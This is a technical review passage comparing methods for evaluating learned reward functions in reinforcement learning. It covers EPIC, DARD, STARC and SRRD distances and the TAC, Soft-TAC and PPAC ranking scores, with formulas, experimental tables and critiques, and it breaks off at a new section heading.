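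If the canonical forms of a learned reward and the true reward have a correlation of 0.82, the distance is √(0.18/2) = √0.09 = 0.30. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.10. Uncorrelated rewards are 0.71 apart, and exactly opposite ones are 1 apart.

The square root makes the distance obey the triangle inequality, which helps when the true reward takes a lot of resources to evaluate. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in to the true reward once and comparing all candidates with the stand-in. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a candidate is 0.20 from the stand-in, the candidate is between 0.15 and 0.25 from the true reward. For systems already in use, Wulfe and colleagues propose a similar check in which engineers compare a retrained reward with an earlier version that worked well.

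### What an EPIC distance says about policies

Gleave and colleagues proved that the distance limits regret. If $\pi_A$ is optimal for the true reward $R_A$ and $\pi_B$ is optimal for the learned reward $R_B$, then

$$G_A(\pi_A)-G_A(\pi_B)\le\frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D(R_A,R_B)$$

Here $G_A$ is the expected return under the true reward, and $\|R_A\|_2$ measures the typical size of the rewards. K is at least 1 and grows when the coverage distribution contains too few of the transitions that the two policies make. The regret goes to zero as the distance goes to zero, whatever the environment's dynamics.

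The bound is loose at realistic distances. If every reward is −1 or 1 and γ is 0.95, returns lie between −20 and 20, so no policy's return can be more than 40 below the optimum. Even with K = 1, the bound is 320 times the distance, so it is informative only when the distance is below 0.125. With K = 10, the distance has to be below 0.0125.

Experiments are therefore better evidence that the distance is useful. Gleave and colleagues tested it in PointMaze, where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards from reward labels by regression, from preferences, and from demonstrations using two versions of AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning). They then trained policies on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

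| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ground truth | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| regression | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

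The distances clearly separate the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, including in the maze with the moved wall. But no distance falls between 0.07 and 0.4, so the experiment doesn't show whether EPIC can rank rewards of similar quality.

Gleave and colleagues wrote the Mirage reward by hand to make the distance misleading. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. An agent acting at random rarely gets there, so with random coverage Mirage had the smallest distance of the five rewards, even though its policy was one of the worst. Adding rollouts from an expert policy raised the distance to 0.397, because the mixed rollouts often went around the wall and then strayed from the goal. Rollouts from the expert alone gave a distance of almost zero. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions,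 but an evaluator who doesn't know where a learned reward is wrong can't be sure that the coverage is broad enough.

### Transitions that never occur

EPIC's averages pair each state with next states chosen independently of it, so they include jumps between states that no action connects. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has 10,000 pairs of a starting state and a next state. An agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of these transitions, so at least 96% of the pairs are impossible.

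Gleave and colleagues deliberately included transitions that are impossible in training, because they may become possible after deployment. Their example compares two rewards for a small grid, one of which has a large penalty for falling off a cliff. If the agent always moves where it intends to, both rewards have the same optimal policy. If it sometimes slips, the reward with the cliff penalty makes a longer, safer route optimal. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, while a test with trained policies on the grid without slipping could wrongly show them to be equivalent.

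This works for a handwritten reward, which has a sensible value for any transition. A learned reward is fitted only to the transitions in its training data. Wulfe and colleagues point out that its value for other transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across the room, is likely to be arbitrary, and EPIC averages many such values into the canonical form.

### DARD

Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Its canonical form is

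$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')-m_T(s)+\gamma\,m_T(s')-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(S',A,S'')\right]$$

The formula resembles EPIC's, but $m_T(x)$ averages only over next states the model predicts after x. In the last term, A is a random action, S' is a state the model predicts after s, and S'' is one it predicts after s'. Shaping still cancels, and the last two steps are the same as in EPIC.

Only the last term can still contain impossible transitions, because S'' follows s' and not S'. Suppose an agent on a line moves one cell left or right at random, and that s is cell 0 and s' is cell 1. S' is then −1 or 1, and S'' is 0 or 2. Three of the four possible pairs of S' and S'' are ordinary moves, and the fourth is a jump of three cells, from −1 to 2. EPIC pairs states at random, so on a line of 100 cells only about 2% of its pairs would be ordinary moves.

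Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers to a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, a jointed arm reaches for a target. They trained policies on each reward and measured the return under the true reward. These are the distances with random coverage, averaged over five runs:

| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
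|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ground truth | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| shaped, with noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| regression, trained on impossible transitions too | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

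The two regression rows are the best evidence for the paper's explanation. Both regression rewards led to good policies, but in Bouncing Balls, the EPIC distance was 0.690 for the ordinary one and 0.014 for the one trained on impossible transitions. In both environments, the regression reward had a smaller DARD distance than the preference reward, which matches the returns.

The table also shows that a distance doesn't predict the size of the loss in return. In Reacher, an increase in DARD from 0.050 to 0.064 goes with a drop in return from 82.3 to 32.8. In Bouncing Balls, the preference reward led to a better policy than the ground truth did, although its distance was larger. Wulfe and colleagues fitted the learned rewards to the shaped reward, and shaping can make training easier, a benefit that no distance can predict if it ignores shaping.

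They also generated 128 random rewards for Reacher by varying the weights on the distance to the target, the size of the actions and a bonus for reaching the target. Small DARD distances generally went with high returns. Much of this relationship depended on whether the bonus was positive. A negative bonus teaches the arm to stay away from the target, and a useful distance should detect that.

DARD requires a good transition model. A learned model gave almost the same distances as the simulator in most cases, but it can hide errors in the learned reward. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts collisions because its training data contain so few. Two rewards that differ only in their value for collisions may then appear equivalent, unless the coverage data include some collisions.

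The method also does badly when nearby transitions have almost the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward dominate the comparison. In PointMaze, DARD gave a reward learned by regression a distance of 0.195, compared with 0.015 for EPIC. When each time step was five times as long, so that nearby rewards differed more, DARD's distance fell to 0.016. Wulfe and colleagues had lengthened the time steps in Reacher for the same reason, so the results in the table come from an environment they adapted to suit the method.

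### STARC

*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison) describes a family of distances between reward functions. Each distance takes three steps: canonicalise, normalise and measure.

The canonical form has to remove shaping and also any change that leaves the expected reward of each action the same. Suppose a push succeeds half the time. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has the same expected value as a reward of 0.5 in both cases, so switching between them doesn't change any policy's expected return. Rewards on impossible transitions also have to be removed, because those transitions have zero probability and don't affect the expected reward.

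One suitable canonical form is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right]$$

where S' is the next state after action a, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy π, such as acting at random. The result is how much better an action is than the policy's average. If three actions in a state lead to expected returns of 5, 3 and 1 when the agent acts at random afterwards, their canonical rewards are 2, 0 and −2.

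The second step divides each canonical reward by its size, which removes differences in scale. The third step measures the distance between the results. For example, canonical rewards of (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. Distances measured this way range from 0 to 2.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. This is stricter than requiring the same optimal policy, so the distance would be above zero in Gleave and colleagues' earlier example, where the learned reward ranks the best of three states correctly but swaps the other two.

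### The regret bounds

Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy under the true and the learned reward. Suppose an agent switches from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$, which is at least as good under the learned reward. *STARC* contains a proof that the true return lost in the switch is limited by

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right)d(R_1,R_2)$$

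For at least one such switch, the loss is also no smaller than the same expression with U replaced by a smaller constant L. If true returns range from 0 to 100, the distance is 0.05, U is 4 and L is 1, then no switch that looks acceptable under the learned reward lowers the true return by more than 20, and at least one lowers it by 5 or more. Worst-case regret is therefore low if and only if the distance is small.

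These values of U and L are invented. The theorems establish that such constants exist for each environment and each distance in the family, but an evaluator must work out U before turning a distance of 0.05 into a maximum loss. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions, and they cover every pair of policies, including many that no training run would produce.

All distances with both bounds agree up to constant factors, and *STARC* presents this as essentially a complete answer to how to measure the difference between rewards. But two such distances can rank the same pair of learned rewards differently. If they agree only to within a factor of 3, one could place the two learned rewards at 0.1 and 0.2 from the known reward, while the other places them at 0.2 and 0.1.

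EPIC has neither bound in this form. Its bound is relative to the size of the rewards, not to the range of returns that policies can achieve, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose the weights are again (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), but the large component of the canonical rewards now applies only to impossible transitions. The small component then determines all behaviour, and the two rewards lead to opposite policies. Their correlation is still 0.98, so their EPIC distance is only 0.10. Reducing the small weights to ±0.01 lowers the distance to 0.01, but the policies remain opposite.

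EPIC can also give a positive distance between two rewards that rank all policies identically. Suppose each reward is positive only for one action in one state, the same for both. One reward is larger if the action leads to state X, and the other is larger if it leads to state Y. Under both rewards, policies that take this action more are better, but the rewards' canonical forms differ.

Part of this criticism follows from a difference in purpose. Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that holds for any dynamics, and they had already noted that no such distance can give a lower bound on regret. For example, if every action leads to a random state, all policies are equally good and the regret is zero for any pair of rewards. A STARC distance applies to one environment and has to be recalculated if the dynamics change.

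DARD uses the environment's dynamics, but *STARC* notes that it has no proven regret bound and that impossible transitions can still affect it. In a cycle of three states, two rewards that are zero on every possible transition but differ on impossible ones can have a positive DARD distance, even though every policy has a return of zero under both.

### How STARC distances performed

The main experiment in *STARC* compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards, in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. For each distance, it measured the correlation with the regret of optimal policies:

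| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL, Euclidean length | 0.856 |
| STARC with VAL, sum of absolute values | 0.873 |

By squared correlation, EPIC accounts for about 61% of the variation in regret and the Euclidean STARC distance for about 73%. The choice of normalisation and distance measure can matter more than the canonical form. With one combination, the correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell to 0.052. The experiment used random tables of numbers as rewards instead of trained networks, so it does not test the problem DARD was designed to solve, which is that a network's reward values are unreliable on transitions outside its training data.

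In larger environments, VAL needs an estimate of $V^{\pi}$, usually from another neural network. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* objects that this can take about as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison is meant to avoid. The added computation is a real drawback, but the policy π stays fixed, so the agent doesn't have to discover good behaviour, and failing to do so can't spoil the result.

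Noise is a more serious problem. *STARC* reports estimated distances from the true reward in Reacher, where the exact values are known or easy to predict for three of the four rewards:

| Reward | Estimated distance | Exact or expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| true reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| true reward plus a second, less valuable target | 1.26 | small |
| random | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
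| negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimates are in the right order, so they can still rank candidates. But a reward equivalent to the true one has an estimated distance of 0.90, almost halfway to the maximum, and an evaluator who saw only that number would wrongly reject it. Estimating the distance to a shaped copy of the true reward, as in the first row, gives a baseline for judging the other estimates.

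### Comparing rewards on incomplete data

Recorded data often cover only a few of the possible transitions, and the rewards for the rest may be unknown. The canonical form can then fail to remove shaping. In the cup example, if the data lack the move from the table back to the counter and the averages use only the other three transitions, the EPIC distance between the original and shaped rewards is 0.08 instead of 0.

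*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* proposes SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance) for such data. SRRD adds more averages to the canonical form to make the result depend less on which transitions are missing, and it needs neither a value function nor a trained policy. The experiments range from grids to the video game StarCraft II and hospital records. In one, a classifier used the distances to recognise which agent a reward had been inferred from. Rewards from the same agent were more similar under SRRD than under earlier distances, and rewards from different agents were less similar. This is good evidence that SRRD handles missing data, but recognising agents is easier than predicting how well a policy trained on a reward will perform.

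EPIC is still in use. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025), a paper on learning robot rewards from video, adapts it to rewards that depend only on the image the robot sees, not on its action. This simplifies the canonical form, but the evaluator still has to choose the images on which to compare the two rewards.

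## Scoring a reward by how it ranks trajectories and policies

For most real tasks, nobody has a ground-truth reward from which to measure a learned reward's distance, but people can still say which of two trajectories is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), and Wang and colleagues proposed the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC). Both scores start from such comparisons.

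### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

TAC is Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that allows for ties, between a person's preferences and the order of the returns under the reward:

$$\text{TAC}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward order the same way, and $Q$ is the number they order differently. $X_0$ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts those that tie only for the person. None of these counts includes pairs that tie for both.

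TAC can compare policies as well as single trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car that can drive safely to its destination (return 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A fourth option is a policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking matches theirs on the other five of the six pairs, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

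A simpler reward gives 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. The expected returns are then 1 for safe driving, 0.9 for the risky policy, and 0 for both parking and crashing. Four pairs agree, one disagrees, and one ties only under this reward, so TAC is (4 − 1)/√(6 × 5) = 0.55.

Without ties, P + Q is the number of pairs N, and the accuracy a is P/N. The formula then reduces to

$$\text{TAC}=\frac{P-Q}{N}=2a-1$$

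An accuracy of 85% corresponds to a TAC of 0.70, and guessing gives a TAC of 0. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses this version to discard bad rewards before training. A language model writes many candidate rewards for a racing game, and only those with the highest TAC are used for training. Training a production-level agent for this game takes about ten days, so each discarded candidate can save a lot of computing time.

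Without ties, TAC therefore contains the same information as accuracy on the same pairs. Its standard error is twice as large because its scale is twice as long.

Ties can make very different rewards look alike. If a reward ties a share x of the pairs and orders the rest correctly, and the person's ranking has no ties, TAC is √(1 − x). A reward that ties half the pairs, and so gives no guidance on them, scores 0.71, about the same as one that orders 85% of the pairs correctly and gives wrong guidance on the other 15%. An evaluator should therefore report the number of ties next to the score.

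Muslimani and colleagues proved that, for infinitely long trajectories, potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of two trajectories or policies if and only if they have the same distribution of starting states. If the distributions differ, a suitable potential can reverse the order and so change TAC.

When a simulator provides the true reward, TAC can also compare a learned reward with it. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) does this with 500 trajectories from a single starting state. These form 124,750 pairs, which are labelled using the true reward, so no human labels are needed. But the trajectories come from different stages of training on the true reward, so they may not include the odd behaviour that a faulty reward would encourage.

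### Rank correlations on different pairs

Published accuracies and rank correlations often can't be converted into each other because they are computed on different pairs. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a paper on predicting rewards from images, measures accuracy on pairs whose true rewards differ by at least 0.01 on a normalised scale. It describes its Kendall's tau as using only consecutive pairs, whereas the usual version uses all pairs. Consecutive pairs are harder to order because their rewards are closest, especially in random trajectories, where the reward stays low throughout.

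Kendall's tau also gives a mistake at the top of the ranking the same weight as one at the bottom. Suppose five trajectories have true returns of 100, 60, 40, 20 and 0. Reward X swaps the best two and reward Y swaps the worst two. Each gets nine of ten pairs right and has a TAC of 0.8, but an agent that picks the top trajectory loses 40 with X and nothing with Y. *FOUNDER* (2025), a paper on training agents for open-ended tasks, reports this loss as Regret@k:

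$$\text{Regret@}k=\max_{i}V_i-\max_{j\in\text{top }k}V_j$$

V is the true return, and the top k are the trajectories that the learned reward ranks highest. Here Regret@1 is 40 for X and 0 for Y, and Regret@2 is 0 for both. The measure requires true returns, so it is mostly limited to simulators.

### How many comparisons TAC needs

People can't rank hundreds of trajectories, so Muslimani and colleagues tested how well a small set can replace a large one. They used the grid game in which an agent must eat and drink, with the task's own score standing in for a person's preferences. They scored 54 reward functions on 1,200 trajectories and then on smaller random sets, and measured with Kendall's tau how well the two rankings of the 54 rewards agreed. These are averages over 50 draws:

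| Trajectories | Possible pairs | Agreement with 1,200 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 300 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.98 |

Ignoring ties, an agreement of 0.83 means that the small set orders about 91% of reward pairs the same way as the large one. The 12 trajectories were a deliberate mixture of low, medium and high scores, and 12 similar trajectories would probably do worse.

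In a later test, Muslimani and colleagues used 118 preferences between drives in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. For several reward functions, they calculated TAC on 30 random sets of 25, 50, 75 and 100 preferences. The average score barely changed with set size, and its standard error shrank as the sets grew. They conclude that TAC is robust even with few preferences.

That conclusion is too generous. For any simple proportion, the average over many random samples stays close to the full value, but an evaluator normally has only one sample. A reward with an accuracy of 85% has a TAC of 0.70. With 25 independent pairs, the standard error of TAC is 0.14, so a single set could easily give 0.55 or 0.85. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.07. The test also makes the larger sets look more stable than they are, because any two sets of 100 drawn from the same 118 preferences mostly overlap.

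Muslimani and colleagues also calculated returns on segments of 50 to 1,000 time steps, and compared them with people's judgements of the full drives, which lasted 2,040 to 12,407 steps. Segments of at least 500 steps gave results comparable to the full drives, while shorter ones matched less well. This suggests that an evaluator can save computation by scoring only part of a long drive. It doesn't show that people could give equally useful labels after watching only a short part.

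### Showing TAC to people who design rewards

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between two finished reward functions at a time for the grid game. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without TAC and 93% of the time with it. Most pairs had one reward that worked and one that hardly worked. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward spent on average fewer than 2 of 200 steps not hungry, compared with about 30 to 52 for agents trained on the better one.

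In the 2026 study by Muslimani and colleagues, another 11 practitioners had the harder task of choosing eight weights for a reward in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each, and every participant could review 15 of these pairs. Five participants saw the returns of the clips under their current weights, and the other six also saw TAC.

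Agents trained on the final rewards landed between the flags in 63% of episodes when the participant had seen TAC and 20% when not. Participants with TAC also reported a lower workload, 2.81 against 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the individual results in order of TAC:

| TAC of the final reward | Successful landings | Did the participant see TAC? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 99% | yes |
| 0.76 | 100% | yes |
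| 0.75 | 60% | yes |
| 0.73 | 17% | yes |
| 0.68 | 0% | no |
| 0.64 | 99% | no |
| 0.62 | 100% | yes |
| 0.61 | 0% | no |
| 0.42 | 0% | yes |
| 0.41 | 0% | no |
| 0.24 | 0% | no |

The evidence that TAC helped is weak. The reported p-value of 0.042 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same numbers gives 0.083. The 20% average also comes entirely from one participant whose reward worked almost perfectly, while the other four in that group had no successful landings.

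The rank correlation between TAC and landing success across the 11 rewards is 0.65. All three rewards that scored below 0.6 failed, but between 0.6 and 0.75 the score is a poor predictor of success. Lunar Lander's default reward has a TAC of only 0.62, yet agents trained on it always landed successfully.

A reward can have a good TAC and still train an agent poorly. The reward with a TAC of 0.73, for example, gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. Such a reward can rank finished landings well, but an untrained agent rarely lands safely by chance, so it has little to learn from. Under the tie formula, a reward that orders no pairs wrongly can reach 0.73 even if it leaves 47% of them tied.

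### Training on the score itself

Tuning by hand was laborious even with TAC, so Muslimani and colleagues went on to learn the weights automatically. TAC itself doesn't work as a training loss, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no pair's order and so leaves the score the same. *Soft-TAC* replaces the count of correct pairs with a smooth function:

$$\text{Soft-TAC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\tanh(\alpha\,\Delta G_i)$$

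Here $\Delta G_i$ is the return of the first trajectory minus that of the second, and $y_i$ is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. As α grows, Soft-TAC approaches TAC if there are no ties. The training loss is 1 − Soft-TAC, and the experiments used α = 1.

Soft-TAC and cross-entropy treat badly misordered pairs very differently. In this table, the gap is the preferred trajectory's return minus the rejected trajectory's return, and the push is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly training acts to widen the gap.

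| Gap | Soft-TAC loss | Soft-TAC push | Cross-entropy loss | Cross-entropy push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 1.96 | 0.07 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −5 | 2.00 | 0.0002 | 5.01 | 0.99 |

With Soft-TAC, a pair with a gap of −5 has almost no effect on training. This helps if the label is wrong but hurts if the label is right and the model is wrong. Muslimani and colleagues prove that in the limit of large α, wrong labels don't change which reward is best under Soft-TAC. They assume that every label is more likely to be right than wrong and that some reward in the model class fits all the true preferences.

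They illustrate the difference with five items with values from 0 to 4 and a reward equal to the value times a single weight. Four labels prefer the larger of two neighbouring values, and a fifth, wrong label prefers 2 over 4. Soft-TAC raised the weight to about 2.3, while cross-entropy raised it only slightly. Cross-entropy is lowest at a weight of about 0.53. But any positive weight orders the pairs identically, so TAC is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6 in both cases. The larger weight changes behaviour only if the reward has other parts that stay fixed.

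In Gran Turismo 7, the researchers learned one or two weights of a longer reward and kept the rest fixed. To teach fast driving, they learned only the weight for progress along the track, from 1,429 pairs labelled by lap time. Cross-entropy gave a weight of about 0.5, and Soft-TAC usually gave 7 to 8. For aggressive and timid driving, they learned the weights for overtaking and collisions. The default column shows the game's existing reward.

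| Desired style | Measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |
| aggressive | collisions | 24.1 | 19.0 | 9.3 |
| aggressive | times off the track | 7.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| timid | collisions | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| timid | overtaking attempts | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

Soft-TAC produced more distinct driving styles than cross-entropy. After correction for multiple tests, the improvement in lap time was significant (p = 0.003), but none of the differences for timid driving were.

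TAC hardly reflected the gain in speed. The fast-driving rewards scored 0.97 with Soft-TAC and 0.965 with cross-entropy, a difference of about four pairs out of 1,429, but the lap times differed by seven seconds. A heavier weight on progress would probably produce faster laps regardless of how it was chosen, so the faster laps are weaker evidence for the loss function than they seem.

The timid rewards had negative TAC, at −0.24 to −0.27 for Soft-TAC and −0.27 to −0.32 for cross-entropy, so they ordered nearly two thirds of the pairs against the labels. Agents trained on them still drove more timidly than agents trained on the default reward. The fixed parts of the reward probably favoured the aggressive drives by more than the two learned weights could offset. TAC scores the whole reward, so it can be negative even when those two weights change the behaviour in the right direction.

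In the other experiments, the whole reward was learned, which makes them a better test of the loss function. In Lunar Lander, agents landed successfully 70% of the time with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, over ten training runs each, but the difference was not significant. For the Reacher arm and the one-legged Hopper robot, which hops forward, the rewards were neural networks trained on ratings from an earlier user study. In Reacher, each person gave about 159 ratings, which yielded 8,880 to 11,181 usable pairs after the 11% to 27% of pairs with equal ratings were discarded.

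In Reacher, the average return was −23.3 with Soft-TAC and −30.6 with cross-entropy, and Soft-TAC did better for six of the seven people (p = 0.055, again one-sided). In Hopper, the average was 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with cross-entropy, and each loss did better for three of the six people. Soft-TAC therefore looks like a reasonable alternative to cross-entropy, but its advantage is unproven when the whole reward is learned.

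### Ranking a chain of policies with PPAC

Wang and colleagues argue that pairwise comparisons are too coarse to separate very good rewards from moderately good ones. PPAC uses the same comparisons to build a series of policies that get steadily better, then checks whether the candidate reward puts those policies in the same order. It assumes that all preferred trajectories come from one expert policy, that all rejected ones come from one weaker policy, and that the two trajectories in each pair start in the same state. The procedure has six steps:

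1. Estimate the expert's Q-function from the preferred trajectories. The Q-value $Q^E(s,a)$ is the return expected after taking action a in state s and then behaving like the expert. The algorithm, SPOIL, alternates between raising the Q-values of the expert's actions relative to those of a current policy and shifting that policy towards actions with high Q-values.
2. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories. This is the first and weakest policy, $\pi_1$.
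3. Improve it by making actions with high Q-values more likely:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s)\propto\pi_k(a|s)\,e^{Q^E(s,a)/\alpha}$$

4. Repeat until the policy stops changing, and keep K policies that are about evenly spaced in estimated value.
5. Run each of the K policies from the starting state of every preference pair, and average the returns under the candidate reward.
6. For each starting state, calculate the Spearman correlation between the order of these returns and the order of the chain. PPAC is the average over all starting states.

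Suppose a state has two actions, a good one with a Q-value of 2 and a bad one with a Q-value of 1, and $\pi_1$ takes the good action 20% of the time. With α = 1, four successive updates raise this to 40%, 65%, 83% and 93%.

The Spearman correlation compares the positions in two rankings. If $d_k$ is the difference between policy k's positions in the two rankings, then without ties

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

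If a candidate reward swaps two neighbours in a ranking of five, the squared rank differences add up to 2 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Kendall's tau for the same ranking is 0.8.

PPAC never trains a policy on a candidate reward, so a failed training run can't make one candidate look worse than another. But it does train policies of its own, and a poor Q-function can spoil the chain for every candidate. An evaluator needs to build the chain only once and can then score each new candidate on the same rollouts. Running the policies requires a simulator or a safe place to test them, whereas TAC needs only recorded trajectories.

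An update can fail to improve the policy from some states even when the Q-function is exact, although Wang and colleagues state that every such update improves the policy from every state. Suppose a robot can choose a safe route with a return of 9 or a narrow route with a sharp corner. The narrow route returns 10 if the robot steers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The first policy chooses each route half the time and steers correctly 1% of the time, so its expected return is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.55.

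The narrow route has the higher Q-value because the expert would steer correctly. With α = 10, one update raises the probability of the narrow route to 52.5% but the probability of correct steering to only 2.7%, so the expected return falls to 4.42. A stronger update with α = 1 raises the expected return to 9.7. Depending on α, the order of a chain can therefore be wrong even without estimation error.

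### The DoorKey and HalfCheetah results

Wang and colleagues tested PPAC in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent needs a key to open a door and reach a goal, and in HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot runs forward. They built five rewards. One was a shaped reward equivalent to the true reward, and they expected the others to be progressively worse. A good reward should have a low STARC distance from the true reward and high TAC and PPAC.

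| Reward | DoorKey: STARC | DoorKey: TAC | DoorKey: PPAC | HalfCheetah: STARC | HalfCheetah: TAC | HalfCheetah: PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true reward | 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| true reward with shaping | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| small bonus for a second goal | 1.66 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| large bonus for a second goal | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
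| constant or random | 1.60 | −1.00 | −0.94 | 1.89 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

PPAC is the only measure here that gives the shaped reward the same score as the true one and also separates the two rewards that have a second goal. The true reward scored almost 1, so the chains were nearly in the right order. Checking this order requires the true reward, which an evaluator who needs PPAC doesn't have.

The estimated STARC distance for the shaped reward was large, although the exact distance is zero. In HalfCheetah, this equivalent reward had a larger estimated distance than a reward with a small bonus for a second goal. As in Reacher, the likely cause is estimation error, not the definition of the distance.

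Four rewards of different quality all had a TAC of 1.00, but the test was easy because every pair compared a fully trained policy with one medium-skill version from earlier in training. Each policy provided five trajectories per task in DoorKey and 50 in HalfCheetah. Any reward that consistently prefers the better of these two policies gets a perfect TAC. For example, if neither policy reaches the second goal, a bonus for reaching it changes none of the returns, so TAC can't detect it.

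Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories with qualitatively different behaviour for this reason. PPAC had such variety because it created 5 policies in DoorKey and 20 in HalfCheetah. A fairer test would also calculate TAC on those policies, which would give 190 pairs for each starting state in HalfCheetah. Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation usually behave similarly on the same ranking, so most of PPAC's advantage probably comes from the extra policies and not from using a list instead of pairs.

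PPAC also depends on the choice of policies. In one variant, Wang and colleagues took the chain from successive stages of a different imitation method. In HalfCheetah, that variant gave 0.98 to the first three rewards and 0.95 to the one with the large bonus, so the scores barely distinguished it from the others.

The scores of −1.00 in the last row are misleading as well. In DoorKey, the expert reaches the goal sooner, so a positive constant at every step gives the expert a lower return than the slower policy. A negative constant would reverse every pair and score 1.00. Similarly, multiplying HalfCheetah's random reward by −1 would raise its TAC to 1.00 and its PPAC to 0.93 without adding any information about the task. An evaluator should therefore score many random rewards before using them as a baseline.

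The five rewards were also designed by hand, and their quality ranking comes from that design rather than from policies trained on them. If the small bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged, a PPAC of 0.64 understates that reward's quality.

Assuming a single expert is a bigger problem with real preferences. In the Lunar Lander study, some pairs showed two failures, and the person preferred a quick crash to a crash after a long hover because the quick crash used less fuel. PPAC would treat the quick crash as expert behaviour and learn Q-values from it. TAC can use the same label because it requires only that one trajectory is better than the other.

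## Whether the scores predict policy performance in control and robotics

A reward function can do well on held-out pairs and still produce a bad policy. The test pairs come from behaviour recorded beforehand, whereas a policy in training repeats whatever earns the most under the learned reward. If the reward overrates a behaviour the policy can reach, training tends to steer the policy towards it.

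### How optimisation finds the errors

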